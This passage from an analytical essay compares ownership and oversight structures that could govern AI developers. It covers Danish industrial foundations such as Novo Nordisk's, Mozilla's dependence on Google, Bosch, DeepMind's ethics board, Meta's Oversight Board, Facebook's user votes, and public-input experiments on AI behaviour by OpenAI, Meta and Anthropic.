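The foundation has so many votes because Novo Holdings owns A shares, each of which carries ten times as many votes as a publicly traded B share. If A shares make up 25 of every 100 shares, they carry 250 of the 325 votes, or about 77%. Reuters' *Novo Nordisk chair touts OTC future for Wegovy* (2025) gives the same figure for the foundation's actual voting rights. The foundation also receives at least a quarter of the dividends, so, unlike Anthropic's trustees, it gains when the company does well.

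A foundation's charter sets out its purposes and takes the place of an owner's wishes. Danish law makes the founder's gift of shares irrevocable, but it does not require the foundation to give anything to charity. Under the Hempel Foundation's charter, which Hansmann and Thomsen consider typical, the foundation's first aim is to keep the founder's companies going, and once that aim is met it supports good causes from the profits. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has philanthropic objectives, and Novo Holdings describes its job as earning attractive long-term returns for the foundation.

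Most Danish foundation boards choose their own successors, but the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation. Directors receive fixed pay, which averaged about $13,000 a year among the foundations Hansmann and Thomsen studied. Nobody outside the board can normally remove a director.

The Danish authorities check that a foundation obeys the law and its charter. They cannot intervene in business decisions, and they can replace directors only for gross violations, which do not include bad management. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of one recent case in which they had done so, involving a foundation set up to evade creditors. Private parties generally cannot sue over mismanagement. The Danish system therefore protects a foundation's control of its company very well but does little to make the foundation use that control wisely.

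### The foundation replaces the company's board

On 21 October 2025, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that its board and the foundation could not agree on who should sit on the board. The board wanted to add a few directors with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a much larger change. Seven directors, including the chair, Helge Lund, stepped down at a shareholders' meeting on 14 November (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already chaired the foundation and had run the company from 2000 to 2016, became chair.

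The company's shares had fallen 36% that year. BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma's Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership* describes how the company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly and to pharmacies selling copies of its drugs. Sørensen said the old board had perhaps been too slow to recognise changes in the American market. When an analyst called the intervention "a bit of a coup", Sørensen objected to the word but said the foundation did not want to govern this way in future.

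The foundation's votes changed the outcome, because the old board disagreed and lost. But the foundation used them to speed up a commercial recovery. It gave Sørensen two or three years to help the new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, restore growth, and to find another chair. Neither task concerned the price of the company's drugs or patients' access to them. The restructuring that the foundation endorsed had already eliminated thousands of jobs and closed entire research divisions, according to BioSpace. A recovery would serve the foundation's charitable aims indirectly, since dividends help pay for its grants, but any investor with 77% of the votes and a falling share price might have done the same.

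OpenAI's nonprofit board had lost a comparable fight two years earlier, although its legal position was also strong. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had practical advantages. It was replacing directors rather than a popular chief executive, and it supported the current one. Nobody was offering to hire the whole workforce. The company also funded itself by selling drugs, so it did not need investors' money for its next year of work.

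Minority investors objected to the change, and Reuters reported concern about one person chairing both boards. These investors could not stop the foundation, but they could sell their shares. Thielst (2026), in *Novo forsøger at genvinde tillid*, interviewed two who sold after the company bought other businesses instead of buying back its shares. One of them, Kurt Kara of the Danish fund manager Maj Invest, thinks Novo Nordisk should give up its own research and become a competent manufacturer. The foundation's votes let the company ignore such advice, and that could protect research that takes decades to pay off.

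Majken Schultz, chair of the Carlsberg Foundation, told Kongskov (2026) in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk* that the dispute had confirmed that her foundation should go in the opposite direction. She wants the brewer to understand any "red lines" the foundation has, and the foundation to have the right advisers ready for a crisis.

### Survival, borrowing and profit

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) makes the broadest comparison of Danish companies. It covers 394 foundation-owned firms and about 50,000 others, using data from 2003 to 2012 and leaving out banks and other financial firms. The foundation-owned firms had 817 employees on average, against 38 for the others, so the paper also compares them separately with large firms and with family firms.

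| Measure | Foundation-owned firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Share of assets funded by owners' money, not debt | 52% | 42% |
| Senior managers leaving per year | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Score on an index of long-term behaviour (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The survival gap is very large partly because a founder typically hands a company to a foundation about 30 years after starting it. Firms that failed young never had the chance to join the foundation-owned group. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also looked at firms that had already reached age 30. By age 60, 80% of the ordinary firms had gone, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones.

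That is still a large difference, though "gone" includes firms that merged or were sold, even healthy ones whose factories and staff carried on. Danish foundations generally refuse to sell, so some of the gap reflects that refusal rather than better management. After adjusting for size and profits, the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that foundation-owned firms were less likely than family firms to close or merge in a given year.

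The finding on debt is more robust. After similar adjustments, the share of assets funded by owners' money rather than debt was 11 percentage points higher in foundation-owned firms than in other firms, and 6 points higher than in family firms. Low debt helps a company survive a bad year, but it also limits how fast the company can expand.

Foundation-owned firms lost about 0.07 fewer managers a year than other firms, after adjusting for the number of managers at each firm. The unadjusted figures appear to show higher turnover only because foundation-owned firms have more managers who could leave. The study counted only top executives, so it does not show whether ordinary staff stayed longer. The two groups did not differ significantly on its index of how firms treated employees, which covered pay, changes in headcount and downsizing.

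Hansmann and Thomsen review studies of foundation-owned companies in Denmark, Germany and Sweden, which found returns similar to those of companies with ordinary owners. Economists who focus on agency costs would expect poor results, because the directors have fixed pay and secure seats. In slides on 121 Danish foundation-owned companies, Thomsen reports returns at least as high as those of other companies, with lower risk but lower growth.

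These comparisons may overstate how well foundation-owned companies perform. Foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable ordinary companies and take them off the Danish stock exchange, which lowers the average for those that remain. A foundation-owned company that is short of capital may also pursue only its best projects, which would raise its average return even though it had passed up other profitable work.

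### The distance between the two boards

Hansmann and Thomsen avoided some of these problems by comparing foundation-owned companies with one another. They studied 110 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and scored each on features that separate a foundation from its company, such as different offices, outside shareholders and different directors. On average, the companies earned about 5% a year on their assets. Those that shared at most two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, and those that shared more earned 3.8%.

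Returns were highest, however, when some of the foundation's directors, rather than none, also sat on the company's board, but no more than a quarter of them (typically one or two people). This is probably because a foundation board made up of the company's own directors has to judge itself, while one with no link to the company may know too little to judge it. By this measure, the heavy overlap between OpenAI's two boards is a weakness.

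The evidence that distance improves results is weaker than the evidence that the two go together. A profitable company can more easily afford separate offices and extra directors, so good results might produce the distance. To test this, Hansmann and Thomsen scored 84 of the companies on their 1998 structure. A higher score predicted better profits in 2003–2008, but high profits in 1998 did not predict a higher score later. This supports their explanation, but the test is not decisive because profits vary so much from year to year.

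The link was no longer significant when the study compared each company only with itself over time. That result is hard to interpret because the structures barely changed in five years, which left little variation to measure. The study gives a good reason to avoid overlapping boards, but no reliable estimate of how much a company would gain by removing a few shared directors.

Counting shared directors can also fail to show who holds power. After the November 2025 meeting, Sørensen appears to have been the only person on the boards of both Novo Nordisk and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, so the company would still count as well separated. But he chaired both boards, and the foundation classes him as a non-independent member of its board for that reason.

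### Lasting is different from serving the public

Survival, debt and returns don't show whether a company's products are safe or whether it gave up profit to avoid harming someone. A cigarette maker could survive for a century with little debt and high returns. The studies support foundation ownership as a way to keep a company independent and solvent, but AI developers claim more than that for their structures.

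The most direct public benefit is the money that foundations give away, and about half of Danish foundations' donations go to basic research. But Hansmann and Thomsen expected a general charitable purpose, among other features, to raise profits, because directors who want to give away more money have a reason to earn more. A foundation that funds medical research from an AI developer's dividends would be similarly tempted to put profit first when a safety test threatened to delay a product.

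Selection bias complicates even the evidence on survival and profit. Founders rarely set up a foundation to own a failing business, so foundations probably received better companies than average. Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that this explains today's results, because half the companies in their sample had belonged to foundations for more than fifty years and any early advantage should have faded.

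Danish savings banks suggest that the origin of a foundation matters. A 1988 law let cooperative savings banks become listed companies controlled by new foundations. These foundations had no celebrated founder whose work the directors felt bound to continue, and the banks had a long record of mediocre results. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009, and some failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks. The law had required most of each foundation's directors to come from the bank's board, a rule that parliament dropped in 2011. It is impossible to say how much of the damage came from overlapping boards, the lack of a founder or the dangers of banking, but the banks show that foundation ownership alone does not make a company careful. Thomsen and colleagues oppose forcing companies to adopt it, because the companies that chose it may be the ones it suits.

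### Mozilla and Google's money

The Mozilla Foundation, an American nonprofit, owns the company that makes the Firefox web browser. The company has no outside shareholders, so the foundation's control is more complete than the Novo Nordisk Foundation's. Mozilla says it judges its businesses by a "double bottom line" of mission and money.

Most of Mozilla's money comes from Google, which makes the rival browser Chrome and pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Mozilla's finance chief testified in 2025 that these payments supplied about 85% of Firefox's revenue. Mozilla (2025) reports Firefox-related income of $658.5 million for 2024. In Hansmann's terms, Google is a patron that would be very hard to replace, much as Microsoft was for OpenAI in 2023.

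This dependence has put Mozilla in an awkward position in the American government's case against Google. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he banned exclusive search deals for six years but let Google keep paying browser makers. The government appealed against allowing those payments. Mozilla told the appeals court that losing them could force it to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026).

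Mozilla, which says it "was born to challenge a tech monopoly", was asking a court to let Google, a monopolist, keep paying it. Google's *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026) cites testimony from Mozilla and Apple that they feature Google because its search is the best for their users.

Mozilla does have a public-interest argument. Mozilla's *The future of the web depends on getting this right* describes Gecko, its browser engine (the software that turns a website's code into a page), as the only major one still competing with those of big technology companies. Mozilla asks the court to spare payments to independent browsers, but does not defend Google's payments to companies that also make phones or operating systems. Judge Mehta worried that if payments were banned, browser makers might keep Google as the default and receive nothing for it, according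 to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026).

The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) makes the opposing case that the payments are the mechanism the judge had condemned. Mozilla may be right that a ban would hurt competition between browsers. But opposing a ban fits both its mission and its need for income, so its stance is poor evidence of which one it would put first.

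The threat to Firefox may also be less immediate than Mozilla's wording suggests. Mozilla has about $1.4 billion in reserves and planned to spend about $650 million in 2026. If it could draw on all its reserves, they would cover just over two years of spending at that rate, even with no income. Firefox could still become unsustainable after that, and Mozilla might reasonably prefer to save some reserves for other work.

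Mozilla left Google in late 2014, when it signed a five-year deal that made Yahoo the default search engine for American users. FOSS Force, a news site about open-source software, calls the deal problematic. Mozilla went back to Google in 2017. The switch reduced its dependence on Google for a time, but Yahoo also paid for the position, so Mozilla was not clearly sacrificing revenue for principle.

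Mozilla's charitable work is small compared with its browser business. Mozilla says its companies paid $18.6 million in royalties to the foundation's programmes in 2023. The Libre News' *Behind Mozilla's Finances*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the foundation laid off its advocacy and global programmes teams in October 2024, cutting its headcount by 30%. A spokesperson said advocacy would remain central and that other teams would continue it. Mozilla planned to devote about 80% of its 2026 spending to core products such as Firefox. This may be the best way to advance its mission, since a browser with about 200 million monthly users probably does more for privacy than a campaign would, but it also makes the mission depend heavily on a product that Google pays for.

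### Bosch, American tax law and steward ownership

Foundation ownership can support expensive engineering. Bosch, a German maker of car parts and industrial machinery, separates financial ownership from voting control even more sharply than Novo Nordisk does. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of its shares but has no votes, and a separate trust holds about 93% of the votes with almost no financial stake. Bosch has mostly financed its growth from its own profits. An AI developer would struggle to do the same because it needs vast sums before it has profits to reinvest.

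The arrangement is harder to set up in the United States, where tax law since 1969 has generally prevented a private foundation, which usually gets its money from one family or company, from owning more than 20% of a business's voting shares. Congress worried that rich families were using foundations to keep control of their companies and avoid tax while giving little to charity. The limit does not apply to public charities, which have broader support, so the Mozilla Foundation can own its subsidiaries outright. A few older arrangements also survived, including the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey.

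In 2018 Congress added an exception, often named after the food company Newman's Own. A private foundation may now own a whole business if it meets these main conditions:

- It holds all the voting shares and did not buy them.
- The business pays all its net operating income to the foundation, apart from reasonable reserves.
- The donor and the donor's family do not run the business, and most of the foundation's directors are independent of both.

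The exception suits a salad dressing company that a wealthy founder gives away, but it would not suit an AI developer because the developer has to share its profits with investors and reinvest most of its income in computing power.

European campaigners for steward ownership want a similar commitment without requiring a foundation. In a steward-owned company, people closely involved in the business hold the votes and cannot sell control for private gain. Profits mainly serve the company's purpose, though it can still pay a return to those who finance it. Germany's governing parties promised in their 2025 coalition agreement to create such a legal form, a "company with tied assets". In the version German legal scholars drafted, shareholders would keep their votes but could not take out the profits or the value the business had built up.

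This resembles the asset lock on British community interest companies, except that the business would not need to benefit a community. The lock would remove the temptation to sell out, and it would prohibit the kind of unlimited claim on future profits that SoftBank reportedly wanted from OpenAI. But the people holding the votes could still release a dangerous product to gain influence or beat a rival.

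## Oversight boards and public votes that companies set up for themselves

A company can also keep its ordinary ownership structure and let an outside panel or the public make particular decisions. Google reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought the AI lab DeepMind in 2014. Facebook let users vote on its rules from 2009 to 2012 and later created an Oversight Board to judge disputed posts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have asked members of the public how AI should behave. None of these outsiders elects the company's directors, so their power depends on what the company promised and how easily it can withdraw the promise.

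### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders wanted Google's money and computing power without giving up control of their most important work. According to 9to5Google, which drew on an article in the magazine 1843, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before Google bought DeepMind. The agreement reportedly prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. All three founders were rumoured to sit on the board, but DeepMind declined to name its members.

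If this account is right, Google agreed to give up control of what might become its most valuable asset. But the board would take control only once DeepMind had built AGI, and someone would have to decide when that had happened. It was also doubtful that the contract could be enforced, because Google owned the other party once it bought DeepMind. A parent company and its subsidiary can usually agree to change a contract between them unless someone else, such as a founder, has rights under it.

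DeepMind's managers spent years seeking more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofits among their proposals. Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to neither and called off the talks in April 2021. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff on a video call, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off DeepMind talks*.

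Hassabis also told them an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder, sat on it, but he had already moved to Google. Executives can spot a harmful project, but their careers depend on the company they are reviewing. If this board replaced the one in the original agreement, Google's managers would decide what happens to DeepMind's AGI. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI team, to speed up its response to ChatGPT.

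DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale to Google, when they could still refuse to sell. By the time of the 2021 talks, Google had funded DeepMind for seven years, and the founders had little left to withhold except their own labour.

### The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, published far more about its arrangement. Its Oversight Board is a panel of academics, journalists, former politicians and other public figures who decide whether the company was right to remove a post or leave it up. The Board began hearing cases in October 2020.

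Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019) created a Delaware purpose trust, the same general form that Anthropic later used. *Independence With a Purpose* (Thomas, Duda and Maurer, 2019) describes this as a creative use of Delaware trust law. The trust owns a company that contracts with the Board's members and hires its staff, so Facebook does not employ the members directly. Facebook put in $130 million at the start and cannot take the money back, although it can swap the trust's assets for others of equal value.

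Meta still has a good deal of influence over the Oversight Board. It appoints the trustees, and it chose the Board's first co-chairs and then picked the other original members with them. A committee of the Board now selects candidates, and the trustees formally appoint them. The Oversight Board's charter (2023) lets the trustees remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for deciding a case in a way Meta dislikes. Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the Board, so Meta cannot rewrite it alone but can block any change that would give the Board more power.

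### How a case reaches the Board

Suppose Meta removes a video of a protest. The person who posted it must first appeal to Meta and lose. The case can then go to the Board, as can an appeal from someone who reported a post that Meta left up. Meta can also refer cases itself. The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) set out what happens next:

1. A committee of members chooses cases by majority vote, normally within 90 days. It looks for cases that could guide future decisions.
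2. A panel of five members, including at least one from the region most affected, studies the case and votes.
3. The whole Board reviews the draft, and a majority can send it to a new panel.
4. The Board publishes its decision, usually within 90 days of announcing that it has taken the case.

The Board can decide emergency cases within 30 days. It issues short "summary" decisions when Meta has already admitted a mistake.

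The Board's bylaws exclude WhatsApp, private messages, Marketplace listings and decisions about intellectual property from review, unless Meta chooses to include them later. They also exclude cases where a ruling could expose Meta to criminal liability or government penalties.

If the panel orders Meta to restore the protest video, the charter requires Meta to comply unless doing so would break the law. For identical posts in a similar context, Meta only has to consider whether applying the ruling is technically and operationally feasible. The panel might also recommend that Meta change the rule that led to the removal. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days, but it may reject the recommendation.

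In two rulings in September 2026, the Oversight Board ordered Facebook to remove deepfakes (realistic fake videos) of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*. Meta had left up the video of the councillor, which the Board found contained hate speech against refugees, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026). Meta had to remove both videos but could reject all nine recommendations.

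The Oversight Board's charter sets no penalty for ignoring a binding ruling. In the trust agreement, Facebook said only that it "intend[s] to follow" the Board's decisions on individual posts. The real sanction is publicity, which should work well for a single post because anyone can see whether it is still there. Outsiders would find it much harder to check whether Meta has retrained its moderators or adjusted an automated filter.

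### Appeals, decisions and recommendations

The Board hears a tiny fraction of the disputes it receives. By June 2021, it had received about 524,000 appeals, from which it had selected 21 cases and completed 17, according to its first transparency report. Its 2024 annual report shows that it received 558,235 appeals that year, 33% more than in 2023. It issued 65 decisions, or roughly one for every 8,600 appeals, and 31 of them were summary decisions.

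Rulings on so few posts can't correct Meta's mistakes one by one, so the Board's wider influence depends on its recommendations. It had made 317 by the time of that report, and describes about three-quarters of them as implemented, in progress or work that Meta says it already does. The breakdown, from August 2025, is less flattering:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta implemented it | 60 |
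| Published information shows that Meta partly implemented it | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already did, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined | 46 |
| Meta left it out or changed its meaning | 26 |

Outsiders can fully confirm only the changes in the table's first row, which make up 19% of the recommendations in the table. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The report's appendix tracks 89 that were still open or had recently closed. Meta lists 21 of these as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term work and 2 as needing no further updates.

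Some of the completed recommendations affected many more people than any ruling on a single post. Meta began labelling AI-generated content in May 2024 after the Board called for it. Over 29 days that October, Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labelled items. Meta might have added labels anyway, as other platforms were doing.

The Board's advice on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", is a better example of its influence. Meta had removed more content because of this word than because of any other, since it treated "shaheed" as praise whenever users applied it to someone on its list of dangerous people. The Board recommended a narrower rule, and Meta effectively ended the blanket ban. After the change, the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word was 19.5% higher, though events in the Middle East could explain part of that increase because the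 Board compared two different periods. The new rule made Meta's platforms freer at some risk to the company's reputation, but it probably cost Meta little money.

### The Trump case and the changes of January 2025

The Board's most famous case concerned Donald Trump, whose accounts Facebook suspended indefinitely in January 2021 after a crowd stormed the US Capitol. Facebook asked the Board to review the decision. In May the Board upheld the suspension but found that it should not be indefinite, because Facebook's rules contained no such penalty. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proportionate one. Facebook set a two-year suspension and restored the accounts in early 2023.

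Facebook had given the Board real power over a decision with large political consequences, since the Board could have ordered it to restore Trump's accounts at once. But Facebook declined to answer some of the Board's questions, including whether the design of the news feed had made Trump's posts more visible. The Board could judge Trump's posts and Facebook's punishment of him, but it could not make the company explain or change the system that spread the posts.

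When Facebook referred the case, it also failed to mention cross-check, an internal system that gave prominent users' posts extra review. The Oversight Board later complained that the company had "not been fully forthcoming" about it. After press reports about cross-check, Facebook agreed to share documents and asked the Board for advice on reforming the system. As at OpenAI before 2023, overseers with formal authority did not know about something they were supposed to oversee.

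In January 2025 Meta made much larger changes without consulting the Board. It ended its partnerships with American fact-checkers and began replacing them with Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts. A note appears when contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta also dropped restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and stopped scanning proactively for less serious violations, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

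The Board responded in April with 17 recommendations and criticised Meta for acting "hastily", according to Geo News's *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* (2025), but it could not reverse the new policy. Under its charter, the Board must judge decisions against Meta's own policies and values, with particular attention to human rights when content has been removed. If Meta loosens a rule, a post that the Board could once have ordered Meta to remove may become acceptable, so Meta can change the outcome of future cases without defying a ruling.

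*Community Notes PAO* (2026) records Meta's request for a "policy advisory opinion" on taking Community Notes abroad. Meta asked only which factors should lead it to leave a country out. The Board's opinion in March 2026 did not assess the end of Meta's American fact-checking. It warned that notes could cause harm in repressive countries and during some elections and conflicts, and asked Meta to send it the criteria for its country decisions every six months. Meta replied that it was "implementing in part", and that it would keep the Board informed and discuss the form of its reports.

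In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Venezuela and Nicaragua. The International Fact-Checking Network accused the company of disregarding the Board's advice about polarised and unstable countries, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*. The accusation is a little early, because Meta is not yet showing the notes to users and is still paying fact-checkers there. But Meta has said it plans to move away from fact-checking in these countries if the tests succeed, and the Board had repeatedly urged it not to treat notes as a replacement for fact-checking.

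The Board has also extended its reach by reviewing, for the first time, how Meta disables whole accounts, and in June 2026 it raised "due process concerns", as Bell (2026) reports in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. In October the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for restricting Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's advertising accounts and an account belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement, before elections. It also noted that Meta still had not published measures of how well its election safeguards worked, which the Board had recommended after Brazil's 2022 election. That delay is far longer than the months a binding ruling on one post takes.

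### Who pays for the Oversight Board

The trust protects money that Meta has already given, but Meta does not have to give more. The bylaws initially promised at least six years of funding, but the trust agreement, which takes priority if the two conflict, requires almost no further contributions from anyone.

Meta added $150 million in 2022 and another $30 million in 2024 to fund the Board through 2027. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, planned more cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. In May the Board's co-chair Paolo Carozza announced that Meta had committed enough money for the Board to continue through 2028. The new contribution was $13 million, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue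 Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*.

These payments have become much smaller, though they cover different periods and so do not measure the Board's yearly budget. Carozza's announcement is compatible with Platformer's report, since neither includes a commitment to fund the Board after 2028. One option under discussion was for the trust to set up a new body to work for other technology companies. That would preserve the institution, but it would no longer bind Meta.

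A board in this position has a reason to avoid angering its funder. The October 2026 statement suggests the board still speaks out. But a company can weaken its overseers without silencing them, by shrinking their staff and sending them fewer important questions.

### Facebook's user votes

Facebook had earlier tried giving power to its users directly. In February 2009 it changed its terms of service, and many users feared it was claiming permanent rights over their photos and messages. Facebook withdrew the change and promised users a vote on major revisions. The result would be binding if at least 30% of active users voted, and advisory otherwise.

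| Vote | Voters | Turnout | Result | Facebook's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | 0.32% | About 75% for the new terms | Adopted the new terms |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for keeping the old terms | Adopted the new terms |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.067% | 88% for keeping the old terms | Adopted the new terms |

In 2009 Facebook waived its 30% turnout threshold, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). It also said it would consider lowering the threshold for future votes, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*. It still hadn't lowered it by 2012, when users opposed its proposals twice. After the June vote, Facebook cited the low turnout and went ahead, according to the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. Facebook therefore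 waived the threshold only when users agreed with it.

The December proposal would abolish voting. It also covered how Facebook used personal data, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, warned that Facebook would combine its data with Instagram's. East Idaho News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along with Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) gives the final tally as 589,141 votes for the existing rules and 79,731 for the new ones. To block the change, opponents needed a total turnout of about 300 million, nearly 450 times the number who voted. Not voting had the same effect as supporting the company, so the 79,731 votes for the proposal did not help it pass.

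Facebook said it abolished user votes because the system rewarded "the quantity of comments over their quality". Under its rules, a proposal went to a vote if enough users commented on it, and campaigners could reach that number by asking supporters to paste in the same text. The complaint was reasonable, but Facebook could have changed what triggered a vote instead of abolishing votes altogether.

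Critics thought the system was meant to fail. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice your vote* called it a farce, noting that Facebook notified only the roughly 2 million people who had "liked" its governance page. The December vote partly tested this criticism, because Facebook emailed more than a billion users, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*. Turnout rose but stayed under 0.1%, so poor publicity explains only a small part of the problem. Most people will not study two long legal documents to cast one vote among a billion, so the 30% threshold made the vote safe for the company.

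### Grants and forums for public input on AI

AI developers have since recruited and consulted small groups of people, which avoids the turnout problem. A random sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate the share of people who hold a view to within about three percentage points, and the developer can give participants time and information. But a small group cannot pressure a company the way 300 million voters might, and the company usually chooses the questions.

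In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in what it called "democratic inputs to AI". Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. One winner, the Meaning Alignment Institute, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should answer difficult questions, such as a request for advice about an abortion. The chatbot asked about the values behind each answer, and other participants judged which of two values was wiser in that situation. The researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph", in which arrows point from one value to another that people thought was wiser. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well.

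That result suggests that people can accept an outcome on a divisive subject even if they would have chosen a different one. It does not show that a model trained on the graph would behave better. OpenAI had said the experiments were not meant to bind its decisions, at least for the time being. In January 2024 it set up a team to develop the ideas, which led to its larger study in 2025.

Meta's community forums use a method from Stanford University called deliberative polling. Participants answer a survey, read balanced background material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. The difference between the two sets of answers shows how discussion changed their views. A 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality involved more than 6,000 people from 32 countries. An October 2023 forum on AI chatbots involved 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and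 the United States.

Most participants in the second forum accepted chatbots that seem human or remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. Both features are commercially useful to Meta, so it did not have to give up anything to agree. Meta treated the findings as advice. If participants had rejected either feature, the forum would have been a better test of whether Meta would give up something valuable. In 2025 Meta joined other companies, including Cohere, Oracle and PayPal, in a Stanford forum on AI agents. A shared forum makes it harder for one company to choose convenient questions, but participants still cannot bind any of the companies.

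### Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution

Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project in 2023, went furthest in using public opinion to train a model. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a written set of principles for its behaviour. The experiment tested what would happen if the public wrote one.

The researchers recruited about 1,000 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They started with 21 examples, contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 34 per person. Polis sorted the participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike.

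The researchers then looked for statements that both groups supported. Polis gives each statement a score for this, known as group-aware consensus. If A people in a group agree with a statement and N people in that group vote on it, the group's support is roughly

(A + 1) / (N + 2)

Polis calculates a statement's consensus score by multiplying its levels of support in each group. Suppose one group has 700 voters and the other has 300. Statement X has 90% support in the first group and 20% in the second, while statement Y has 60% in both. X would win an ordinary vote by 69% to 60%, but its consensus score is about 0.18, against 0.36 for Y. The method therefore protects smaller groups from being outvoted. It also tends to leave out questions that divide the public, such as whether an AI should put individual freedom or the common good first.

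People at Anthropic and its partner still made many choices. They removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to use in training, merged duplicates and reworded the rest as instructions for comparing two answers. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

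Anthropic then trained two small models, one on the public constitution and the other on the company's own. In this kind of training, a model first criticises and rewrites its answers according to the constitution's principles, and learns from the improved versions. It then judges pairs of answers by the same principles, and these judgments are used as rewards in a further stage of training.

The two models performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, including age, race and disability. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to recast the question in a positive way than to refuse to answer. The two models' answers reflected similar political views.

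The experiment shows that a company can train a usable model on principles the public helped write, without an obvious loss of ability. The results on bias are more tentative, because they come from one pair of models and the two constitutions also differed in wording and length. The public's principles may have reduced bias, or their phrasing may have worked better in training.

Participants could not make Anthropic release the public model, and Anthropic did not release it. But the experiment made a small, traceable contribution to a released model. In March 2024 Anthropic took a principle on respect for disability rights from the public constitution and added it to the constitution it used for Claude 3. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which it wrote itself with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but without a public vote.

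### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's largest study of this kind was about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed answers to questions on sensitive subjects. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings.

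OpenAI gave the Model Spec to an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, and asked it to rank the same answers according to the document. Participants, who did not read the Spec, agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure probably somewhat overstates how closely the Spec matches public opinion. GPT-5 Thinking had already been trained on data about human preferences, which may have helped it predict what people would like where the Spec was vague. OpenAI acknowledges this problem. The figure also depends on the prompts OpenAI chose, and a different selection could have produced a different result.

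OpenAI looked for possible changes in two ways. In one, a model analyzed the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed subtler points, such as how people wanted a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not read the answers of a much larger group.

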